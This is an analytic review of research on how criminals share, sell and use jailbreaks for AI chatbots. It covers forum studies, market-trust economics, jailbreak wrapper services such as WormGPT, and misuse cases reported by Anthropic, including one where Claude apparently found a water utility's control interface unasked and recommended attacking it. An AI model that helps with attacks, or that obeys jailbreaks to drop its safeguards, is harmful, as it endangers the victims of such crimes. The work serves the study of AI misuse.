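Dupont and colleagues had access to some forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors cybercrime forums, and searched for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025. The search returned 12,707 threads. They kept 163, containing 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums.

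The researchers rated the technical level of each thread. About 40% showed no knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use, 28% showed some ability to assess AI tools and suggest fixes, and 32% showed mastery. These aren't proportions of people, because novices and experts often share a thread. Novices could read the expert discussions, although the researchers point out that experts may have kept their best methods to themselves. An unknown number of contributors may also have been security analysts posing as criminals.

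Ways to bypass safeguards made up 12.8% of the subjects the researchers recorded. Members compared which models were easiest to jailbreak and shared academic papers on new methods. They disagreed about what this would do for beginners. One member said AI had lowered the barrier "a little bit" but that good malware still required advanced knowledge, then admitted they might just be defending their own job. Another was frightened by the thought of a beginner with such powerful tools.

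Dupont and colleagues tried to fit these discussions to Rogers's theory of diffusion, which divides adoption into five stages: learning about an innovation, forming an opinion, deciding, using it, and confirming or reversing the decision. Rogers also divided the S-shaped adoption curve into groups, from the "innovators" (the first 2.5% of adopters) and "early adopters" (the next 13.5%) to the "laggards" (the last 16%). By this scheme, criminal use of AI in early 2025 was still confined to a small group of innovators.

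The researchers found that the simple version of this model fits criminals badly. A farmer choosing a new seed can usually trust the label and ask neighbours how well it grew. Criminals must allow for fake products, informants and rivals who lie. Police operations and new safeguards can also change the value of a method after someone has adopted it. Dupont and colleagues call influences that hold back adoption "change retardants", which include rumours, fear of arrest and well-known failures.

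Jailbreak adoption is also hard to plot as a curve because a prompt someone adopted in March may be useless by April, so one person can adopt and abandon a series of prompts. A curve of everyone who has ever used a jailbreak would keep rising even if most of them had given up. Seven months of discussion is also too short to establish the shape of a curve, and Dupont and colleagues call for studies that follow offenders for longer.

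*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) found uneven adoption on the dark-web forum Dread too. The researchers divided fraud discussions into stages and found that most talk of AI concerned building capability. The stages in which offenders carry out the fraud and extract the money contained only eight AI-related events in total, the first of them 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers conclude that their evidence only partly supports the idea that AI lowers the barriers to crime. Fraudsters may discuss their preparations more freely than their crimes, though, so some may have used AI in a fraud without posting about it.

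### Do communities get better at jailbreaking?

Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats, though jailbreaks might be expected to grow more complex if communities were building up skill. The researchers sorted 103,981 conversations into successful jailbreaks, failed jailbreaks and ordinary chats, and compared them on 12 measures.

They expressed each difference as Cliff's delta, which compares every item in one group with every item in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first group's item scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. A result of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. Only three of the 36 differences were more than negligible. The largest was for length, at 0.20. Ignoring ties, this means that a randomly chosen message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from an ordinary chat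 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Users' messages did not become noticeably more complex over time. Creo and colleagues conclude that people are "stuck" at a certain level, perhaps because of limits on language or thinking. They worry that academics could upset this balance by publishing sophisticated methods that others can copy.

More complex text doesn't necessarily show more skill, however, since one well-judged sentence may work better than a page of invented rules. The researchers' toxicity test could also miss skilled jailbreaks that use polite, carefully disguised requests.

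The logs are also a poor record of communities. Some came from hacking events and a site where users shared unusual chats, but when the researchers read a sample of these, most weren't jailbreak attempts. The data on change over time came from one collection, WildChat, whose users are not a dedicated jailbreaking community. The average could also have stayed the same while individual users improved, if experienced users left and beginners replaced them.

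Many people seem to have failed to adapt. When the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023, users' messages hardly changed, although users had a reason to try something cleverer if simple requests had begun to fail. But they may not have cared enough to try. On the underground forums, where members had more to gain, Hughes and colleagues saw jailbreaks become more elaborate as safeguards improved. JailbreakHub's most prolific account also kept adapting its prompts to new models.

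Simple methods were probably enough for most people in Creo and colleagues' data. That explains the flat complexity scores at least as well as a limit on human ingenuity does, and it fits the later forum evidence better. Researchers could test this more directly by following the same people over several model updates and measuring whether they got faster at repairing a prompt that had stopped working.

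### Can unskilled people commit serious crimes with a shared jailbreak?

The argument that they can has four premises:

1. An unskilled person can get hold of a jailbreak that works.
2. The model then provides help that the person couldn't easily find elsewhere.
3. The person can turn that help into a completed crime.
4. A lack of technical skill was what had been stopping the person.

All four have to be true of the same person. Someone who already has working malware doesn't need the model's help, and someone who is afraid of prison may not use it.

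The best-supported claim is that newcomers can get jailbreaks from online communities. Dupont and colleagues found ready-to-use prompts on forums, along with advice on which models refuse least. But after late 2024, members of the forums Hughes and colleagues studied said that working jailbreaks for the leading models had become hard to find. Novices can still use open-weight models, though forum members considered these slower and less capable.

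How much the model adds depends on what else is available. Scripts, stolen website designs and guides circulated on underground forums long before ChatGPT, and many were free, so a chatbot that produces a mediocre version of an existing tool is of very little use to a novice. A chatbot may be more useful to a fraudster who wants fluent messages in a language they don't speak. Dupont expects AI to help scammers sooner and more reliably than malware writers, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*.

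The evidence has changed most on whether newcomers can complete an attack. Forum members in 2024 and 2025 were mostly copying code out of a chatbot and trying to make it work, which exposed the gaps in their knowledge. An AI agent can run the code, read the error and try again, so it does some of the debugging that used to require tacit knowledge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes data thieves who gave Claude a general goal and often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers".

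One of Anthropic's cases involved a lone French-speaking activist who used AI to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The activist also built a search engine for looking up people connected with a political movement and loaded it with tens of millions of stolen records. The harm was serious, but Anthropic doesn't report what the activist could do without AI, and the activist's tools included a custom program for finding exposed passwords to AI services.

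Another case involved two Chinese undergraduates in a group that targeted about fifty organisations. They weren't novices, since they were studying at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. This case and the activist's are better evidence that AI lets a few people do the work of a large team than that it lets beginners do expert work. ASIS International's *Cyber Crime at Scale* draws a similar conclusion from a 2025 extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, in which AI contributed more speed and scale than knowledge.

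An attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, is a closer test of the argument. The attacker had no background in industrial control systems, according to ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026). Claude found the utility's control interface without being asked to and recommended attacking it, so it supplied knowledge the attacker lacked, but the attack failed. ThreatDown has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security products, and one failure doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

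*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. More people with low or moderate skill were using Claude during live attacks, as well as to prepare for them.

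Skill was only weakly correlated with risk (0.28), so it accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the other parts of the score. The least skilled used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*.

These figures show novices attempting more than they once could, but not how many succeeded. Guru and colleagues designed the score to measure how concerning a case was, and state that it doesn't predict whether an attack will work. They selected accounts for which they had enough detail, which probably left out many people who tried something briefly and gave up. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

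The remaining premise, that a lack of technical skill was holding people back, is doubtful for much ordinary cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues argue that offenders already buy or copy most of the technology they need. The dull work of running the business, such as managing customers, avoiding bans and getting the money out, limits them more often. Social learning theory suggests that many people who could learn to commit fraud are also held back because they have never come to see it as acceptable. Spending time with the people who share jailbreaks might change their minds, although the prompt itself can't.

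The forum studies and Anthropic's reports seem to disagree because they describe different groups of people. Hughes and colleagues read a broad sample of forum discussion, most of it by people who achieved little. Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable and novel, and that they aren't typical misuse. If 10,000 novices tried to use AI for a serious attack and ten succeeded, a researcher reading forums would find failure almost everywhere, while a provider could fill a report with the ten successes. Both accounts would be accurate, and the ten successful attackers could still do a great deal of damage.

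Even those successes may not have involved a shared jailbreak. The French-speaking activist accessed Claude with stolen API keys (codes that let software use a model through an account), and Anthropic's description of the case mentions no prompt copied from a forum. Offenders can also get help with ordinary programming without any jailbreak. The evidence that AI makes some less-skilled offenders more capable is therefore much stronger than the evidence that shared jailbreaks make them more capable.

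## Reputation, trust and the few people who supply most of the material

Someone who buys a hacking tool or a stolen card number on an underground forum usually pays a stranger before delivery, and can hardly complain to the police if nothing arrives. Forum users call sellers who take the money and disappear "rippers". Free jailbreaks carry much less risk, but someone who wants to sell a jailbreak, or just persuade others that it works, still has to earn strangers' trust.

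### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 that this kind of doubt can stop a market from working. His best-known example was used cars, where only the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" with hidden faults. Buyers who can't tell will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average, so buyers offer even less.

*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) applies Akerlof's argument to cybercrime and illustrates it with a simple model. Suppose the items for sale have values to their owners spread evenly from $0 to $100, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could see the quality, every item could be sold. If they can't, then at a price of $80, only owners of items worth $80 or less will sell, so the average item on offer is worth $40 to its owner and $60 to a buyer, and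 nobody will pay $80. At $60, the average value to owners drops to $30, and buyers will pay only $45. At any price p, the average item is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. This is always less than p, so nobody trades, even though each item is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

The model applies if sellers know more than buyers, have a reason to exaggerate and can't prove their claims, if many of the goods are bad, and if nobody enforces standards. Herley and Florêncio found all these conditions on the chat channels where people traded stolen card numbers and phishing kits in the 2000s. A seller could sell the same card number to ten people, who would then compete for the same money. A screenshot of a bank balance proved little because anyone could alter it. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers that users posted failed a standard arithmetic check that every genuine number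 passes. A seller accused of cheating could change nicknames and start again.

Herley and Florêncio compare the losses to a tax on every deal. In their example, a card number costs $3.50 and would yield $35 in fraud if it were genuine. A buyer who wants to double their money needs $7 back per card on average, so the price makes sense if only one card in five is genuine and rippers sell the other four. That 80% share is based on assumed figures, not measurements. None of the studies they drew on had confirmed a completed sale.

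Traders can avoid the tax by returning to a partner who was honest last time. Herley and Florêncio concluded that organised groups with reliable partners probably made most of the profit. That left the open channels to newcomers, people who couldn't turn their goods into money themselves, and rippers. Little money could therefore change hands in a busy channel, and adding up the asking prices would greatly exaggerate the amount.

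### How forums try to establish trust

Those chat channels had only a very basic way of recording who had behaved well, while web forums have more ways to do so. According to signalling theory, which the sociologist Diego Gambetta applied to criminals, a claim is believable when an honest trader can make it easily and a cheat can't. One trader's advert, quoted by Herley and Florêncio, promised "you can trust me 100%", but a ripper could make the same promise just as easily.

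In *Criminals and signals*, Décary-Hétu and Leppänen tested the theory on a forum for stolen card and bank data. They found that members who were best at sending and reading signals could expect to earn more. These members may also have been better at other parts of the business, so the finding doesn't show how much the signals helped.

Buyers' comments are the most obvious signal of a seller's trustworthiness. *Examining signals of trust in criminal markets online* (Holt, Smirnova and Hutchings, 2016) covers adverts for stolen card data on six Russian- and English-language forums between 2007 and 2012. About 78% of the adverts had no feedback from buyers. The average advert had 0.58 positive comments and 0.33 negative ones, although one had 32 positive comments. The payment method, the language of the advert and the type of market were related to the feedback a seller received, but the researchers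 judged the signals to be of mixed value. Dishonest sellers can praise themselves from second accounts and post complaints about their rivals.

An advert without feedback may still have led to sales. *Under the Underground* (2018) reports that Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues (2011), in *An analysis of underground forums*, found that members used public messages mainly to advertise and that private messages were a better sign of a likely deal. Buyers may also have warned or reassured one another in private, and researchers who read only the adverts would miss those exchanges.

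Many forums turn votes into a reputation score, but a score means little outside the forum that awarded it. The security company Searchlight Cyber compared a member of the forum Cracked, who had 1,135 points, with a member of Exploit, who had 28. Cracked had about 4.5 million registered users and Exploit about 62,000, so the Exploit member had the higher score relative to the size of the forum. Some paying members of Cracked could also award six points at a time, while members of Exploit could award only one per post.

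An established member can vouch for a newcomer and lose standing if the newcomer cheats. Invitation-only forums require something like this for entry. Buyers seem willing to pay for the extra safety. According to The Register's *Credit card thieves setting up safe seller certifications* (2014), Holt and two colleagues compared public sites with vetted stores and found that stolen cards were cheaper where the risk of a bogus sale was higher. That fits the lemons model, although the vetted stores may simply have sold better cards.

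Sellers can also give away a sample, or let a forum-appointed tester try the product and publish a review. Holt and colleagues note that a ripper, or dishonest seller, can offer to be tested, knowing that the forum won't insist on it. Even when a test is honest, one working card is weak evidence about the other 999 in a batch.

Fewer than 4% of the adverts in Holt and colleagues' sample mentioned escrow, in which a third person holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Escrow protects the buyer from the seller, but both have to trust whoever holds the money. ReliaQuest's *There's No Honor Among Thieves* describes leaked messages between staff and users of Altenen, a forum for card fraud, as compelling evidence that the staff had been cheating members.

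Moderators settle disputes and can ban cheats, known as rippers, or label their accounts as such. According to Trend Micro's *Your Word Is Your Bond*, they usually have to give reasons, so other members can judge whether the decision was fair. A banned ripper loses only the value of the account. Forums make accounts more valuable by basing ranks on age, activity, reputation and the money a member can put up to cover losses, so someone who has spent two years earning a high rank risks more by stealing $50 than someone who registered yesterday.

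This creates a "cold start" problem for honest newcomers, who have no record to point to. Marhanov and colleagues (2024) found that openness mattered most early on, and less once traders had built credibility. Buyers often have little history to go on. In Holt and colleagues' sample, accounts with a beginner's rank posted just over half of the adverts, and senior members posted only about 3%.

### Testing a jailbreak without giving it away

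A buyer can test a jailbreak prompt in minutes by pasting it into the chatbot and asking a forbidden question. This removes much of the uncertainty about quality in Akerlof's model. It also helps explain why strangers on Reddit can swap prompts without escrow or ranks, since a person who tries a bad one loses only a little time.

The test can't show whether the prompt will still work tomorrow. The buyer also can't see how many other people have it, and wider use gives the model's provider more chances to notice it. Herley and Florêncio described a similar problem with spammers' mailing lists, which become less useful each time somebody sends a scam to the same addresses. The seller may also have copied the prompt from a free website. If the product is software, it may contain hidden code. Some phishing kits on the old chat channels secretly sent the stolen passwords to the kit's author.

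Letting buyers test a jailbreak before they pay raises another difficulty, known as Arrow's information paradox after the economist Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962. Buyers can't judge what a piece of information is worth until they know it, but by then they no longer need to pay for it. Someone who has seen a jailbreak prompt can copy it in a second. Inventors can often rely on a patent or a confidentiality agreement, but a person selling jailbreaks to criminals can't easily enforce either.

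The seller could privately run a forbidden question of the buyer's choice and send back the answer. But that answer might have come from an uncensored open-weight model instead of the advertised one, so the buyer still depends partly on the seller's reputation. A seller can also keep the prompt on a private server and charge for access, which lets buyers test the prompt without seeing its text.

### Publish, sell, report or keep private

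Someone who discovers a jailbreak can publish it for admiration, sell it, report it to the provider for a bounty or keep it for private use. The best choice depends on what the discoverer wants, but if they publish the prompt, the provider can read it too and block it.

Suppose the jailbreak will last 60 days if the discoverer keeps it private, 20 days if they sell it and 5 days if they publish it. Reporting it ends its usefulness immediately but earns a $5,000 bounty if the provider accepts the report. Four people might value their options as follows.

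| All figures invented | Hobbyist | Fraudster | Forum seller | Well-known jailbreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of own use, per day | $1 | $100 | $1 | $1 |
| Income from sales, per day | $20 | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Chance of getting the bounty | 20% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Value of fame | $500 | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |
| **Keep private** | $60 | **$6,000** | $60 | $60 |
| **Sell** | $420 | $4,000 | **$4,020** | $2,020 |
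| **Report** | **$1,000** | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |
| **Publish** | $505 | $500 | $5 | **$4,005** |

If the hobbyist sells, for instance, they would get 20 days of private use and sales, worth 20 × ($1 + $20) = $420. Reporting is worth 20% of $5,000, or $1,000. The fraudster and the forum seller have no chance of a bounty because they won't give the provider their real names.

Small changes can alter the decision. The hobbyist does best by reporting the jailbreak as long as the chance of a bounty is above about 10%. If the provider's scheme doesn't cover that kind of jailbreak, publishing is better. For the fraudster, selling cuts the jailbreak's life by two-thirds, so it is worthwhile only if sales bring in more than $200 a day, twice the value of the fraudster's own use.

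Somebody else may also find the same technique. If a rival will probably publish it after 30 days, keeping it private is worth only about $3,500 to the fraudster (30 days of use, plus the five days that a published jailbreak lasts), so selling it immediately for $4,000 would be better.

The example leaves out conscience, fear of arrest and the pleasure of showing off a clever trick, which mattered more than money to many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed. It does suggest why public collections may contain few of the jailbreaks criminals value most, since the person who can make the most money from a technique has the strongest reason to keep it secret.

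### Making a name in public

Some discoverers can report a jailbreak, wait for a fix and then publish it. Others publish at once, as Pliny the Liberator did in June 2026, within days of the release of Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny posted screenshots of the results, along with what Pliny presented as the model's hidden instructions.

Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models. Getting past such a refusal is still a jailbreak by the ordinary definition. Both sides had a reason to prefer their own definition,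 since Pliny's reputation depends on jailbreaking new models and Anthropic's depends partly on its models resisting jailbreaks.

The episode also shows how a public figure can get credit for more than they did. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* (2026) attributes June's export-control ban on Fable 5 to Pliny's viral post, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* traces it to a report by Amazon researchers. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic dealt with the government directly, so its account is better evidence of what prompted the ban. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

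0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, had by its own count already found 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when Pliny's made the news. It had found 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. The lower count for Fable 5 suggests that it was harder to jailbreak, but the suspension cut 0DIN's testing short, so the true number was probably higher. 0DIN also offers a tool for this kind of testing, so it has a reason to stress how many jailbreaks get no public attention. Even so, its figures suggest that the number of famous jailbreaks is a poor guide to how many exist.

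In July 2026, Pliny announced another technique, described it as universal and held back the details for a disclosure period, which gives companies time to fix a flaw before it is published. An announcement like this can bring some fame immediately without letting other people copy the technique. Outsiders can't test it either, so they have to judge the claim by Pliny's record, much as a forum buyer judges a seller by the age and history of an account. Pliny has more reputation to lose from a false claim than an anonymous newcomer does, which makes the announcement more credible, but it isn't evidence that the technique works on every model or for every forbidden request.

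### Who writes most of the posts

Public jailbreakers want attention, but they may not be typical of the people who do most of the writing on criminal forums. *All the Pieces Matter!*, the study of the Dread forum, also measured how unevenly members contributed to discussions of fraud. It covered Dread's main fraud community and eight others that its members often mentioned. Between February 2018 and January 2026, 50,761 accounts wrote 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments in these nine communities.

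The nine communities cover six stages of fraud. Three stages are mainly for sharing knowledge: hacking, obtaining stolen data, and fraud techniques. The other three are practical and concern fake identity documents, defrauding banks, and laundering the proceeds. About 72% of the accounts took part in only one stage. The 8.8% that took part in three or more, whom the researchers call "bridgers", wrote 48.4% of the content. They averaged about 40 posts and comments each, compared with about four for everyone else. The 89 accounts active in all three practical stages and at least one of the others wrote 6.8% of the content.

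These figures don't show that moving between stages makes people productive. Somebody who posts 100 times has far more chances to appear in three stages than somebody who posts twice, so a group chosen for its range will tend to be prolific anyway. The typical bridger was also active for 206 days, compared with less than a day for the typical account outside the group.

The researchers then compared the data with a null model, which simulates people choosing communities at random. They kept the number of communities each person had joined but reassigned the communities at random 500 times. In the real data, 9,226 people took part in both the stolen-data and fraud-technique stages, compared with an average of 2,892 in the simulations. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the simulated counts gives a Z-score of 154, far too large to be due to chance. The fake-document and bank-fraud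 stages shared only 298 people, compared with an expected 1,602, for a Z-score of −38. The researchers concluded that the knowledge-sharing stages form one closely connected group, while people in the practical stages specialise.

The conclusion about specialisation is doubtful because the simulation appears to treat all communities as equally popular. It gives the same expected overlap, about 892 people, for hacking and bank fraud as for laundering and bank fraud, even though the hacking community had 15,025 users and the laundering one only 3,478. If so, two small communities would nearly always share fewer people than the simulation predicts.

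A rough check that allows for group size suggests that these groups overlap more than would be expected by chance. About 4.1% of all accounts took part in the bank-fraud community. At that rate, around 141 of the people who discussed laundering would have taken part too, but 259 did. The other two pairs of practical stages also shared more people than their sizes would predict. Some of this extra overlap probably comes from very active members who post everywhere, but it doesn't support the idea that these groups keep apart.

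AI was a minor subject on Dread. The researchers searched for 32 AI-related terms and found them in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30% of the total. The knowledge-sharing stages contained 86% of these according to the paper's text, but 97% according to the counts in its table. A high share is expected, since those stages contain 91% of all the content. Only the hacking community stands out, with AI terms in 1.04% of its posts and comments. The rate was about 0.14% in the rest of the knowledge-sharing stages and 0.11% in the practical ones.

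Very few of the matches concern jailbreaks. The category that includes jailbreak terms had only 77, and it also covers prompt engineering, custom chatbots and identity checks. The true number may be somewhat higher, because a post about getting ChatGPT to ignore its rules could appear only under "ChatGPT" if it used none of the jailbreak terms. Still, the study is much better evidence about who talks most on a fraud forum than about who supplies jailbreaks.

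Jailbreak sharing looks less concentrated in JailbreakHub, where the 28 most persistent accounts supplied at most 18% of the prompts and accounts that shared only one prompt supplied 45%. But counting prompts may understate the importance of a few inventors, because one person can post a technique that hundreds of others copy and edit.

Counts of activity can also miss people who rarely post. Amadou, Fouad and Motii (2026), in *Can We Unmask the Underground?*, warn that methods for finding a forum's most influential members favour those who post a lot. They instead grouped the members of three underground forums by what they wrote about, and found specialised groups of fewer than 100 people that methods based on who replies to whom had missed. A small group that develops jailbreaks and rarely posts would be easy to overlook for the same reason, although the study wasn't looking for jailbreakers.

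## From free prompt to paid service

Jailbreaks are free on Reddit, but by mid-2023 sellers were charging more than $100 a month for chatbots that promised much the same result. Criminologists call this kind of change commodification, in which a skill or secret becomes a standard product that buyers can use without having the skill. For example, knocking a website offline once meant assembling a network of hijacked computers, but now a customer can pay a "booter" service and type in the target.

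In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg and colleagues (2018) measured how far commodification had gone across cybercrime. They divided criminal businesses into components, such as malware and cashing out stolen money, and looked for each one in six years of data from eight anonymous markets, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. Suppliers offered most of the components, but buyers had limited options and sales were often modest. They conservatively estimated total revenue at $15 million or more between 2011 and 2017, with cashing-out services earning the most. They concluded that commodification was patchier than others had assumed.

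Sellers often end up offering a service instead of a tool. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, which Ben Collier co-wrote, traces this to customer support. Early cybercrime tools were hard to use, so a second market developed to help buyers configure them. As the tools became more standard, their makers found it more profitable to sell access and support together. Researchers call this model cybercrime-as-a-service.

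A jailbreak has to pass three tests to count as a commodity in this sense:

- Standard form: every buyer gets the same thing, and the seller doesn't have to tailor it.
- No skill needed: the buyer can use it without knowing why it works.
- Repeat supply: the buyer can come back next month and get something that still works, because somebody repairs or replaces it.

### Free prompts

A free prompt easily passes the test of standard form, since every copy is identical. It only partly passes the test of skill. Anyone can paste it, but the user has to notice when the model gives a watered-down answer and find another prompt when this one stops working. Free prompts fail the test of repeat supply, because most of the people in JailbreakHub who posted a jailbreak did so only once, so a user can't count on the same person to fix it.

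A free prompt doesn't include access to a model, so the user also needs an account with the model's provider, which can close the account for misuse.

A newcomer to a criminal forum can give away a useful method as advertising, to earn trust before trying to sell anything. Other free material was once for sale. Hughes and colleagues found that developers on underground forums sold scripts that worked well and gave them away once they had lost enough of their effectiveness. If people treat jailbreaks the same way, the free ones will tend to be those that providers have had the longest to block.

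### Prompts for sale, and prompts with a model attached

A few people sell the text of jailbreak prompts. In June 2026, ZeroFox found discussions and offers of jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude models on a Telegram channel. The offers don't show that anyone bought one, and the first buyer can share the text with everyone else.

The earliest commercial example in the research literature is CodeGPT, which somebody advertised on an underground forum on 12 April 2023 for only 10 of the forum's own tokens. It was largely a jailbreak prompt with a brand name, as was MakerGPT, which was offered at the same price. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of chatbots offered for cybercrime, covers both. "Malla" is the researchers' abbreviation for malicious LLM (large language model) application.

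The study covers 212 of these products from 2023. Only 14 were paid services. The other 198 were free projects, with 125 on Quora's site Poe and 73 on FlowGPT. Both sites let users combine a commercial or open model with a custom prompt and publish the result as a chatbot.

FlowGPT's business differed from running a library of prompts because the site also supplied the model. Visitors could open a page and start typing, whereas on an ordinary prompt-sharing site they copy the text and paste it into their own ChatGPT account. They could use a jailbreak without seeing its prompt, and its author didn't need a server. FlowGPT also offered Pygmalion-13B, an open model tuned on sexual material, without explicit rules on how people could use it.

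Lin and colleagues found the projects by searching the two sites for 73 keywords taken from criminal adverts. They used software to pick out projects with unsafe language in their descriptions, then asked each one for malware, phishing emails and scam websites. They counted a project as malicious if it produced something usable in at least one of three attempts at any request, so a chatbot that refused most of the time could still qualify.

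Visitors had used FlowGPT's malicious projects an average of 10,603 times each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular projects that weren't malicious. The researchers call this alarming, though the site counted every use, malicious or not. Most visitors to a chatbot that would write malware if asked may have come for erotic role-play. A few very popular projects could also have raised the average.

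These hosted projects are closer to commodities than loose prompts are, because every visitor gets the same chatbot and needs no skill to open it. A host can remove a project in seconds, so the projects last only as long as the host tolerates or overlooks them. Lin and colleagues reported their findings to Poe and FlowGPT in late 2023, but about 70% of the projects on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT were still available in March 2024. Poe had asked for a list of names, while FlowGPT hadn't replied by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

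A person who hopes to make money from a secret prompt can't rely on a hosted chatbot to protect it either. The creators of 143 of the 198 projects left their prompts visible to anyone. The researchers extracted 54 of the 55 hidden prompts with a well-known method of getting a chatbot to repeat its instructions.

### Wrapper services

A wrapper service adds a jailbreak to the customer's requests, sends them to someone else's model, and returns the answers. The customer pays for a login and never handles the jailbreak prompt. If the model's provider blocks the jailbreak, the operator can write a new one without the customer doing anything. In principle, a wrapper passes all three tests.

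Lin and colleagues searched nine underground forums and markets for 145 terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings. Only 25 advertised a criminal chatbot, and one vendor had posted 11 of those. The listings led the researchers to 14 paid services from 11 vendors. The number of such listings rose from two to 12 in July and August 2023.

The researchers then tried to buy the products. They obtained nine, two as free samples and seven by paying. One vendor grew suspicious of their questions and refused to sell. The makers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took the researchers' money and never sent a login, and other forum users reported similar experiences with WormGPT and FraudGPT. The test results therefore don't include those two, which are among the best-known criminal AI products.

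The researchers tried to identify the models behind the nine products by reading the source code where they had it, or by watching the data passing between the website and their browser. They were still unsure about three products, so they collected 15,114 answers from six candidate models and trained software to recognise each model's style. It was right about 87% of the time on answers not used in training. Across all 212 products, they identified eight underlying models, six of them from OpenAI or Anthropic.

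They sent each product 31 malicious requests, three times each. The table shows how often each product's answers to malware requests contained code that would compile, meaning that a computer could at least process it as a program.

| Service | Advertised price | What it ran on | Code that compiled | Working in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | No |
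| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 65% | No |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 57% | No |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | 52% | No |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt, model not identified | 29% | Yes |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | No |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An uncensored version of Llama 2 | 21% | Yes |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt, model not identified | 11% | Yes |
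| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | Yes |

Price was a poor guide to quality. XXXGPT cost $90 a month and hardly ever produced working code, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and did so more than half the time. The four best performers had all disappeared by March 2024. Three of them depended on older OpenAI models that seldom refused, and they stopped working when OpenAI retired those models on 4 January 2024. OpenAI could therefore shut down these services without finding the sellers. Yet 24 of the 25 adverts were still online, so a count of adverts would have overstated how many services still worked.

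Code that compiles may still be useless. The researchers asked for programs that would exploit two particular security flaws, and 22 of the 50 results compiled, but none worked when tested on the software with those flaws. Some only printed a description of the flaw. On a training system with deliberately simple weaknesses, seven of 39 programs succeeded.

The phishing material was no better, and customers could have copied older scams that were harder to spot. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the services' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5's release. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The survey tested only the writing and design, because it left out sender addresses and web links, which people often use to spot a fake.

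Lin and colleagues point out that the services were cheap compared with ordinary malware, since the most expensive chatbot cost $199 a month and one worm sold for $399. But after two months, a subscriber to that chatbot would have paid $398, almost as much as the worm cost.

### What WormGPT earned, and what its makers admitted

WormGPT is the most famous of these products, and the only one with a published revenue estimate. Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses that its sellers used and counted 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, which they valued at $28,325, or about $16,000 a month.

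That figure may be much too high. The paper reports receipts of about 0.24 bitcoin and 2.4 ether. At that summer's prices, with bitcoin between about $25,000 and $30,000, those amounts were worth roughly $10,000 to $12,000 in total. Either the coin amounts or the dollar values must be wrong. The estimate also leaves out any addresses the researchers didn't find, and includes payments from customers who received nothing.

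Hughes and colleagues quote a forum post from people who said they were the developers of a much-reported criminal chatbot. They complained that the media had exaggerated what they had made. They called it nothing more than "an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak. They also said it ran on GPT-J 6B, an open model that anyone could download for free.

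The researchers masked the product's name, but it was probably WormGPT. WormGPT's adverts named the same model, and its makers said they closed because of media pressure. The makers may have been trying to look harmless once the publicity had become dangerous. But their claim about quality matches what other members had already said on the forums, and the model was available to everyone.

If the post is accurate, WormGPT's sellers took a small free model, added a login page and a name, and charged customers €109 a month to use it remotely. The customers may not have known what they were paying for, or they may have lacked the skill to run the model themselves.

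### The decline of "dark AI"

"Dark AI" is a common label for chatbots that sellers claim to have jailbroken or trained for crime. Developers advertised new ones on most of the major forums until late 2024. In much of the discussion, people were asking for free access. Hughes and colleagues found that talk of dark AI fell after early 2024, as members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. Even at its height, fewer than 25 threads at a time mentioned WormGPT in the forums the researchers covered.

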